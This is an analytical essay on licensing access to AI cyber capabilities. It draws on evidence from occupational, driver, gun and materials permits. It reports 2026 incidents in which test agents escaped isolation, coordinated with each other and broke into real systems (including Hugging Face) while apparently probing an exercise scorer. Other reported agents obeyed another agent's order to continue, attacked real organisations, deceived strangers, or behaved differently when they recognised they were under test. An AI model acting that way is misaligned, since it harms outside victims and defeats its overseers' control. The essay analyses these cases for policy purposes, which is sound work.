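Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting a person. The June order treated a British researcher on Anthropic's staff the same as an unknown customer abroad, and did not restrict an American criminal. The American rules on dangerous pathogens are much narrower. They bar citizens of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, but exempt permanent residents. Issuers of AI permits could likewise apply extra checks to people with specific links to a hostile state and let them show why the concern doesn't apply. This would miss some people a total ban would stop, but it would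 not exclude most of the world's security researchers.

### Minimum conditions for a fair issuer

A private company and a government need different procedures, but an applicant should be able to expect four things from either.

- **Published criteria.** Applicants need to know which facts count and who makes the decision. The issuer can keep its detection methods secret. Vague factors, such as OpenAI's one about the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, need examples, or a reviewer can use them to justify almost any result.
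- **Reasons for refusal.** The issuer should identify the criterion that the applicant failed and the fact behind it. "We could not confirm that you own two of these servers" tells her what to fix. If a government asked for the refusal, the company should disclose that unless the law forbids it.
- **Time limits.** Anthropic sets itself deadlines for its lower cyber tiers but none for the highest. Leading models change so often that an applicant who waits six months may get permission to use one that attackers have already overtaken. An emergency suspension should also end automatically unless the issuer renews it with fresh reasons.
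- **Independent appeal.** Someone outside the team that refused the applicant should be able to reverse the decision. For a brief suspension, that could be another department. For a permanent ban, it should be a body that the provider neither controls nor can dismiss, and several providers could share the cost.

Independent appeal is the hardest condition for a government to meet, because its reason for refusing a permit may be secret. American export control law makes appeal harder still by exempting its decisions from the ordinary judicial review statute, although people can still bring constitutional claims. In some British national security cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected, but generally can't discuss the evidence with them afterwards. That person may therefore lose without learning why, but someone on their side will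 have tested the evidence.

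## What licences in other fields have achieved and cost

An issuer can give reasons, meet deadlines and hear appeals fairly while running a scheme that prevents no harm. The effects of permits are easier to measure in older fields, where states introduced them at different times and records of deaths or crashes already existed.

### Why economists disagree about licences

The usual argument for licensing is that buyers can't judge the quality of what they are buying. A woman hiring a midwife in 1910 could compare prices, but not how well each midwife would handle a haemorrhage. If buyers can't recognise good work, they won't pay extra for it, so skilled people have less reason to train or stay in the trade. A licence sets a minimum standard that buyers don't have to test.

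Harm can also affect people who had no part in the purchase. A man may know exactly how badly he drives and still take the car out, because pedestrians bear some of the risk. Protecting third parties is a better reason to make unlicensed practice an offence than protecting uninformed buyers. A certificate does not protect third parties, but it may be enough if the only problem is buyers' ignorance, because they can use it to decide whom to trust and are still free to hire someone cheaper.

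The case against licences is that they take time and money to get, so fewer people enter the trade and those already in it can charge more. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that American licence holders earn 11% to 18% more than unlicensed workers, though some of that could be payment for greater skill. Licensing can even lower the quality of the service people get, because buyers who can't afford the higher price may turn to someone worse, and practitioners who face less competition may take less care.

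Practitioners also lobby for licences, and not always to protect the public. CLEAR's *New NBER paper* describes research that attributes American licensing laws since 1870 to political incentives as well as market conditions. In the early twentieth century, for example, American doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all deaths in childbirth. Some wanted to abolish midwifery and others to license it. Yet studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. A self-interested campaign can still produce a useful law, as this one seems to have done.

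### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

Between 1900 and 1940, twenty-two American states began requiring midwives to be licensed. At the start of that period, most births took place at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so a death is easier to connect with that person than it would be in a modern hospital.

Anderson and colleagues compared the change in each state's maternal death rate after it passed a licensing law with the change over the same years in states without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between states and any trend that affected the whole country. They had figures from before and after the law for 18 states. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7% to 8%, or roughly 44 deaths per 100,000 births when the average was 648.

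Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall, as they should have if better hygiene in general had caused the fall in maternal deaths. Maternal deaths had not started to fall before the laws. The researchers also found no sign that doctors or midwives were hiding deaths by recording them under other causes.

The laws varied a great deal, which gives some idea of which requirement mattered:

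| Requirement | States | Estimated fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | 5% |
| An exam | 5 | 5% |
| Graduation from a midwifery school | 5 | 13% |

The differences between these groups are not statistically significant, so the school's apparent advantage could be chance. In the first row, an exam seems to have added nothing to basic instruction, which consisted largely of what not to do. Midwives learned to keep clean, to leave forceps alone and to call a doctor when something looked wrong.

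Deaths fell by about 9% in cities and about 4% in the countryside, where the fall was not statistically significant. By many accounts, officials enforced the laws much more strictly in cities.

Licensing did not noticeably reduce the number of women who reported being midwives in the census. But the census mostly missed the relatives and neighbours who helped at births, so nobody knows whether the total supply of help shrank.

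The size of the effect is a little hard to believe for the later years. By 1935, midwives attended only 11% to 13% of births, so deaths among their clients would have had to fall by more than half to reduce all maternal deaths by 7%. Before the First World War, when midwives attended about 40% of births, an 18% fall among their clients would have been enough.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to a modern market. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that when states began to license midwives who weren't nurses, home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. That licence widened parents' choice of who could attend a birth. It is closer to the AI companies' permits, which relax an existing restriction, than to the laws of 1910.

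### Teachers, and trades that only some states license

By 1999, 43 American states required prospective teachers to pass a test. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, Angrist and Guryan (2003) used a national survey of schools to estimate the tests' effect on teachers' pay and educational background, their measure of quality. States had adopted the tests at different times, which allowed a comparison similar to the one for midwives. According to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003), pay rose by 3% to 5% but quality did not rise.

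Even a test that measures something real can fail to improve the average quality of the people who enter a job. It keeps out people who score badly, but preparing for it takes time, and good applicants have other jobs to choose from. Enough of them may go elsewhere to cancel the gain.

Educational background is a poor measure of how much a teacher's pupils learn, so the study can't rule out a benefit in the classroom. Later findings also partly contradict it. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, measured teacher quality by the selectivity of the colleges teachers had attended. They found that stricter rules, especially on coursework, raised the bottom of the range among secondary school teachers, which can happen without much change in the average.

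*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) provides the broadest estimate of costs. It estimates the full effect of a licence, including the training it requires, in occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment.

They found that for every $10 a licence adds to the price of a job, customers value the improvement at about $8. For every $100 a worker spends on the required training, higher wages return about $60. Customers and workers therefore both lose, and workers bear 70% of the loss. The total loss is 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the benefit that workers and customers get from the trade beyond what it costs them.

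The estimate covers only part of what licensing does. It is of little use for judging licensing in medicine or law, which every state licenses, as the Minneapolis Fed explains. Kleiner and Soltas also found that the effects looked better in occupations that more states license, perhaps because states tend to start with the trades where a licence does the most good. And a customer's willingness to pay measures only what the work is worth to her, so the price leaves out the benefit to a neighbour if an electrician's licence stops a fire from spreading next door.

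### Young drivers

Graduated licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. Learners may drive only with a fully licensed adult in the car. They may then drive alone, but not late at night or with a car full of friends, until they qualify for an ordinary licence. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, and most American states have since adopted one.

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022) concludes that these schemes work and that stricter ones appear to prevent more deaths. Injury crashes per young person fell by a median of 21% in the five studies that measured this, with results ranging from 2% to 46%. A separate meta-analysis, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, found 19% fewer accidents but rated the evidence as low quality.

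Some of the fall must come from teenagers driving less, because a night-time ban prevents crashes partly by keeping them off the road. Crashes per licensed driver generally fell too, so fewer licences can't be the whole explanation. None of these figures measures what teenagers lost under the restrictions, such as shifts at work that a 17-year-old couldn't take.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of a licence from other things that make roads safer. After one law took effect in 2007, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, according to *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth*. They also fell by 15% among drivers aged 25 to 29, whom the law didn't target. If crashes among the younger drivers would have fallen by 15% without the law, the law reduced the remaining crashes by about 26%.

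The evidence is fairly consistent. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that the 2011 edition of Russell's review drew on 34 observational studies and no randomised trials. The overview also lists a smaller 1999 review as finding no reduction.

Nobody has properly separated the effects of the components of graduated driver licensing, because governments tend to introduce them together. In 2007, for example, Queensland brought in 100 hours of supervised driving along with limits on passengers, powerful cars and phones (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). Lessons have been studied separately, but *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* cites a review of nine studies that found no convincing evidence that high-school driver education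 reduces crashes. That is a bad sign for the proposed AI driver's licence, which includes lessons but no supervised practice.

### Permits to buy guns

Some American states run a background check when a shop or private seller hands over a gun. Others make the buyer get a permit first, usually from the police. Both involve a check, so comparing them gives an idea of what the permit adds.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) makes that comparison across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. It is another difference-in-differences study, and it adjusts for poverty, other crime, imprisonment and several other gun laws.

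| Rule for buying any gun | Change in gun homicides | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the point of sale, no permit | +3.7% | −5.3% to +13.6% |
| Permit required | −18.3% | −32.0% to −1.9% |

Permits had no significant effect on homicides committed without a gun, which suggests that the fall in gun homicides wasn't part of a general decline in violence. But the interval is so wide that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third. Only seven states introduced permits for all guns in those years, and in about half of them gun homicides were already changing at a somewhat different rate from elsewhere.

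Siegel suggests two reasons why a permit might do more than a background check in a shop. The police search state records, which show domestic violence misdemeanours and restraining orders that a federal database may miss. Applicants also generally have to appear before the police, which may deter people who are buying for somebody else. The study didn't test either explanation.

Estimates of a law's effect also depend on the method used. Studies of a single state often compare it with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that together resembled it before the law changed. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that this method linked Connecticut's 1995 permit law with 40% fewer gun homicides, while difference-in-differences gave a smaller fall.

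Reviewers disagree about how strong this research is. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* finds "strong evidence" that permits reduce gun homicides and suicides. RAND, which is known for strict ratings, found only limited evidence on suicides in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). After reviewing 207 studies, RAND (2026) became more confident that permits may reduce homicides. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs that work, told The Trace (2024) that it is hard to predict what a gun law would do in a state that has never had it.

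People can easily evade a state's gun permit requirement by buying a gun in a state with looser laws. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from permissive ones. The same study nevertheless links permit requirements with fewer gun deaths, both in the states that have them and in neighbouring states. A permit requirement that people can evade may still be worth having if many of those it stops don't travel to buy a gun elsewhere.

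### What the useful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Could anyone count the harm? | Did the requirement bear on it? | Would unlicensed practice come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | Yes, deaths in childbirth | Closely: clean hands, no forceps, call a doctor | More often in cities |
| Young drivers | Yes, crashes | Closely: limits on night driving and passengers | Sometimes, at a police stop |
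| Gun buyers | Yes, homicides | Plausibly: a record of violence | Sometimes, but guns cross state lines |
| Teachers | Only indirectly | Loosely: a written test for work in a classroom | Yes, schools know whom they employ |

The likelier explanation for the teachers' result is that the test had little to do with what makes a good teacher. Poor detection can't explain it, because public schools know who their teachers are. Anderson and colleagues describe similarly disappointing results in health care. Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work seemed to cost more under such rules. Requiring doctors to supervise nurse-midwives didn't change babies' birth weight or injuries, but it led to more caesareans.

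These health studies also differ from the one on early midwives because they tested stricter rules for people who already had training, whereas the early midwifery laws applied to a trade that had no rules. The first few hours of instruction probably prevent more harm than the next few hundred, while every hour adds to the cost of entry.

Enforcement still matters when the requirement is a good one, as the gap between cities and countryside suggests.

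Researchers can detect a licence's benefit only where someone has counted the outcome, so a licence that prevents rare or hidden harm will look like one that merely raises prices. Four schemes are too few to prove a general rule, but their results favour requirements aimed at a specific dangerous act, such as running an exploit on a live system, over general tests of knowledge.

None of the studies tested a fixed limit on the number of people, so they can't show what is lost when Anthropic caps an organisation at 75 Red Team users, or whether the cap prevents anything.

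### How a permit can prevent attacks and still increase break-ins

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 security teams use an agent that finds and exploits software flaws. Each team repairs 20 serious flaws a year that would otherwise have stayed open, or 20,000 in total. If one in 100 of those flaws would have led to a break-in, the teams prevent 200 break-ins a year. Criminals using the same agent cause 60 a year.

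The provider now introduces a strict permit. It stops 80% of the criminals' break-ins, but 30% of the teams end up without access, because the provider refuses them or they give up on the application. The 6,000 flaws they would have repaired stay open and lead to 60 break-ins.

| Break-ins a year | No permit | Strict permit | Strict permit, weaker tools for excluded teams | Looser permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
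| By criminals using the agent | 60 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Through flaws the teams no longer repair | 0 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 72 | 42 | 44 |

The strict permit does what the provider promised, but break-ins rise by 12. The provider might not notice, because its own records would show 48 fewer attacks, and the 60 additional break-ins would seem unrelated to the permit.

In the third case, the excluded teams use weaker tools but still repair half as many flaws as before, which is enough to make the strict permit worthwhile. In the last case, the provider accepts weaker evidence from applicants. This looser permit stops only 60% of the criminals' break-ins but excludes only 10% of the teams, and the total is much lower than under the strict permit.

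With no substitute tools, the strict permit breaks even when it excludes 24% of the teams. Excluding 30% can also be justified if each attack the permit stops would do at least 1.25 times as much damage as each one it lets through, which is quite possible if criminals use the agent mainly against hospitals. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher, and a strict permit would be easy to defend.

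Delay causes harm even if every honest team is eventually approved. If all 1,000 teams stop work for two weeks while they wait for a decision, they leave about 770 flaws open, which leads to about eight more break-ins.

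## Where the comparison with professional licences fails

Midwives, teachers and young drivers do the licensed work themselves. The same is true in almost every field that has licences, but much less so of someone who sets an AI agent to work. The case for copying professional licences rests on four premises:

1. The licensed person performs the act.
2. Her skill and intentions largely determine whether it does harm.
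3. She can do only so much in a day.
4. Someone without a licence has no easy substitute.

If all four are true, an authority can prevent much of the harm by controlling who practises. A surgeon fits them well. She performs the operation herself, her training matters a great deal, she can operate on only a few patients a day, and no hospital will let her use an operating theatre if she loses her licence.

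### Who performs the act

European guilds began certifying craftsmen in the twelfth century. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how control has since passed from users to their tools. A person controls a hammer completely but leaves part of a complex machine's operation to the machine, and the owner of a self-driving car also relies on it to obey the traffic rules. As machines took over professionals' work, somebody had to certify the machines as well as the people.

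Licensed professionals also delegate work. A pharmacist has technicians, and a certified pesticide applicator is responsible for her workers. But a court can also hold these helpers responsible, and they can ask when an instruction makes no sense.

An agent may get its instructions from another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused during the July attack because its task did not cover "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and it complied. No human gave that order or had the chance to refuse it.

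A permit can still cover the earlier decision to start the agent. This makes the permit holder more like the owner of a dangerous dog, who can be legally at fault for a weak fence, than like a surgeon.

### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' abilities on a very hard set of hacking exercises, without the safeguards that its customers' models have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the exercises' automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another were among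 those 198.

OpenAI's staff had the skill to recognise the danger. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how agents had been communicating. They had the affected system rebuilt and the tests restarted, and agents were back on the internet the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring covered these tests.

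Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Anthropic was using exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In six test runs, three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model took passwords and reached a database of real records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third stopped when it identified its target as real.

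Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January, and revised that judgement. It now thinks the models also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the internet was real. The model that had stopped usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test.

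Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one real company became a target because Irregular's engineers had invented a company for an exercise and its name happened to match a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

| Incident | What people got wrong | What the agents did | Could a user permit have prevented it? |
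|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Ran the tests without the usual monitoring and did not pass on early warnings | Broke out of isolation and worked together | Almost certainly not |
| Models from three companies in Irregular's tests | Left the internet open without checking, and used a name that matched a real website | Attacked real systems, sometimes after signs that they were real | Perhaps, if an exam covered checking the set-up |
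| AISI's test | Allowed internet access without live monitoring | Deceived strangers to complete the task | Almost certainly not |

All of these operators would have passed vetting. A competence exam might have helped slightly more, because none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack, and a good exam would test whether operators know to specify this. But Irregular's staff test models professionally and would probably have passed the exam.

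An authority would also struggle to decide whose permit to withdraw. Anthropic made the models and ordered the tests, while Irregular built the exercises. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have reported anyone.

These cases probably understate how much users matter, because they come from organisations that were looking for failures in their own tests. The user's intent matters far more in the deliberate misuse Anthropic reported in September, which ranged from fraud to surveillance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites 44 documented incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many runs went well.

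Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to attack anything. But a high-tier cyber permit gives its holder a model with fewer safeguards and lets her tell it to break into computer systems, much as the testers did.

### One permit and 10,000 agents

Professional licensing limits harm partly because licence holders get tired and can do only so much at once. Surgeons don't need a rule limiting how many operations they perform at the same time, but a person licensed to use AI agents could have thousands of them working at once.

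Irregular found that models attacked real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and each run were independent, an engineer who started one run every working day would expect one such incident in 40 years. A company that started 10,000 agents together would have a 63% chance of at least one that day, even though it could hold the same permit as the engineer and have passed the same exam.

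Unlike a thousand surgeons, a thousand copies of a model might all make the same mistake on the same morning, because their runs are not really independent. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that differences between human operators give some protection against a failure that affects all of them at once.

Agents can also draw one another into misconduct. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 made contact on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

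A permit scheme also needs an applicant, and there may not be one. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent asks a software supplier's agent to find out why a server is slow. The supplier's agent suspects a security flaw and asks a security firm's agent to confirm it by breaking in. The security firm holds a permit, but no person at any of the three organisations has asked for the break-in.

Two rules would deal with much of this. Every request would include the identity of the organisation that started the chain, and an agent could not pass on more authority than it had received. The security firm's agent would then have to refuse, because the hospital never authorised a break-in.

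These rules work only for requests that pass through a provider, and only if every provider in the chain checks them. During its July test, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them.

### What a few months are worth

A surgeon who is struck off loses access to operating theatres, but someone without a cyber permit can still download an open-weight model. That model will probably be a few months behind the best restricted one. Epoch AI put the overall gap at about four months in May 2026. In July, AISI found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

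These estimates are averages from tests, so a particular skill may spread faster or more slowly. If they are roughly right, a permit can only give defenders a head start, because it can't keep a capability from determined criminals for long.

That head start can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws that earlier tools missed, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how many are unrepaired when criminals get an equally good model.

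| Defenders' head start | Open flaws if they repair 15% a month | Open flaws if they repair 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two months | 7,225 | 9,025 |
| Four months | 5,220 | 8,145 |
| Seven months | 3,206 | 6,983 |

When repairs are fast, four months nearly halve the number of flaws criminals can use, and seven months remove about two-thirds. When repairs are slow, as is common for medical equipment and factory controls, four months remove less than a fifth. A permit therefore helps most where owners can install repairs quickly, and helps less with the old hospital machines that people worry about most.

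The head start also begins when the restricted model reaches this level of skill, whether or not defenders can use it yet. If approving them takes two months, a four-month lead shrinks to two and about 2,000 more flaws are left open, even with fast repairs. Blue members without Red approval were still waiting for fewer refusals on Astra almost three months after its release, when much of a four-month lead had gone.

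Substitutes also make refusal less harmful to the person refused. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to a report that Hugging Face defended itself against the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A defender refused by every American provider could have done the same.

Permits for cyber capabilities should therefore have an end date. The issuer could test the best open-weight models every month or two and lift the restriction on any task they do as well as the restricted model. Keeping the restriction after that would mostly inconvenience honest people, although a provider might reasonably keep refusing requests that have no defensive use.

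This reasoning doesn't carry over to biology. Defenders can patch a server in four months, but a vaccine against a new pathogen can take much longer to reach most people. If open-weight models catch up in biology within four months, a permit adds very little protection, and controls on the physical materials matter more.

### Permits for organisations

The failures at OpenAI and Irregular were mostly failures of organisation, so it makes sense to give the permit to the organisation and attach conditions to how it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets such conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They commit to:

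- keeping the test environment off the internet by default, and checking this before each evaluation
- having the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision
- confirming that the exercise has a solution
- telling the model which systems it must not touch, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access
- monitoring the agent live, and ending the run if it exceeds its limits.

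Each condition addresses something that went wrong during the summer. Checking the connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Removing exercises that had no solution would have taken away much of the July agents' reason to cheat. No exam for individual users would address these causes as directly.

The weakness is enforcement, because a commitment to check the internet connection does little unless somebody confirms that the check took place. Anthropic can at least stop supplying an outside tester that breaks its promises, but OpenAI was testing its own models in July, so no supplier could withdraw access. A permit for the organisation would have helped in that case only if somebody outside the company could inspect the tests and stop them.

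### Limits on agents

A cap on the number of agents restores some of the natural limit that a surgeon has. If runs are independent, reducing the number of agents from 10,000 to 50 cuts the expected number of incidents by a factor of 200. But testers need thousands of runs to find rare failures, so a low cap would make dangerous models harder to study.

A cap doesn't limit what a single agent can do, either. In every incident Anthropic reported, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Limits on which machines an agent can reach, which passwords it holds and how long it runs would have been more useful. They apply equally to one agent and to thousands, and don't depend on the user noticing a problem.

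They also have to work quickly. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. During the July tests, the agents exchanged about 280 messages and files in an average half-hour. OpenAI wants to move to automatic shutdown for severe cases, which seems necessary at that speed.

### Licensing the agent as an operator

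If an agent performs the act, perhaps it should take the exam rather than its user. Lohn considered this in 2020, before today's agents existed, and thought it promising but not a near-term approach, because the procedures for licensing operators were designed for people. He expected software standards to suit AI better.

An examiner can test an agent far more thoroughly than they can test a human candidate. About 30,000 independent runs without a failure, which no medical school could ask of a surgeon, would give 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below one in 10,000. The result would also apply to every copy of the agent that runs under the same conditions.

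OpenAI found that models in its hacking exercises could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when given ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. A licence would therefore have to cover the model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and a customer who changed any of them might need a new licence.

An agent may also behave differently because it is taking an exam. Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An examiner can't tell from this whether the newer models would have held back on a real network. Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

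A more capable agent might hide how it would behave. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarises a paper on agents that plan over long periods. To find out whether such an agent would escape human control, an examiner may have to give it a chance to escape. The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, so it proposes a ban rather than a licence.

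An exam is therefore more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. A provider could reasonably refuse to release a model that attacks outsiders in 30% of simulations, whatever reason the model gives. But the absence of attacks in simulations doesn't establish that a model will behave well in real use.

### Controlled drugs and radioactive material

Rules for dangerous materials avoid several of these problems, because they don't assume that the danger depends mainly on the user's skill. An American hospital's licence for radioactive material typically specifies which material the hospital may hold, how much, where and for what purpose. The hospital appoints a radiation safety officer with the authority to stop unsafe work. The rules for controlled drugs are similar. A hospital registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keeps records of its stock and must report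 thefts promptly. Its staff doctors can often prescribe under the hospital's registration, using a code that identifies each doctor.

The equivalent for agents would be a permit that names the organisation, the model, the systems the agents may work on, the number of agents and a person who can stop them all. The permit wouldn't depend on the user performing the act, and its limit on the number of agents would replace the natural limit on how much one person can do.

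In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a sham company and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive material within about a month. They then altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. An AI provider would be harder to fool with an altered licence, because it can look up the limit in its own records and enforce it in software.

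The drug rules failed for a different reason. Over two years in the 2000s, wholesalers shipped almost nine million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people. The wholesalers were registered and the DEA collected data on such shipments, but nobody acted on the data in time, as also happened at OpenAI in late May. A limit that stops the supply automatically is much safer than a record that someone has to read and act on.

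The comparison with dangerous materials fits best, provided that the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can then measure every use and cut off access, which a drug wholesaler can't do once the pills have left the warehouse. If a developer publishes the model's weights, however, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and inspectors can't count the copies or take them back.
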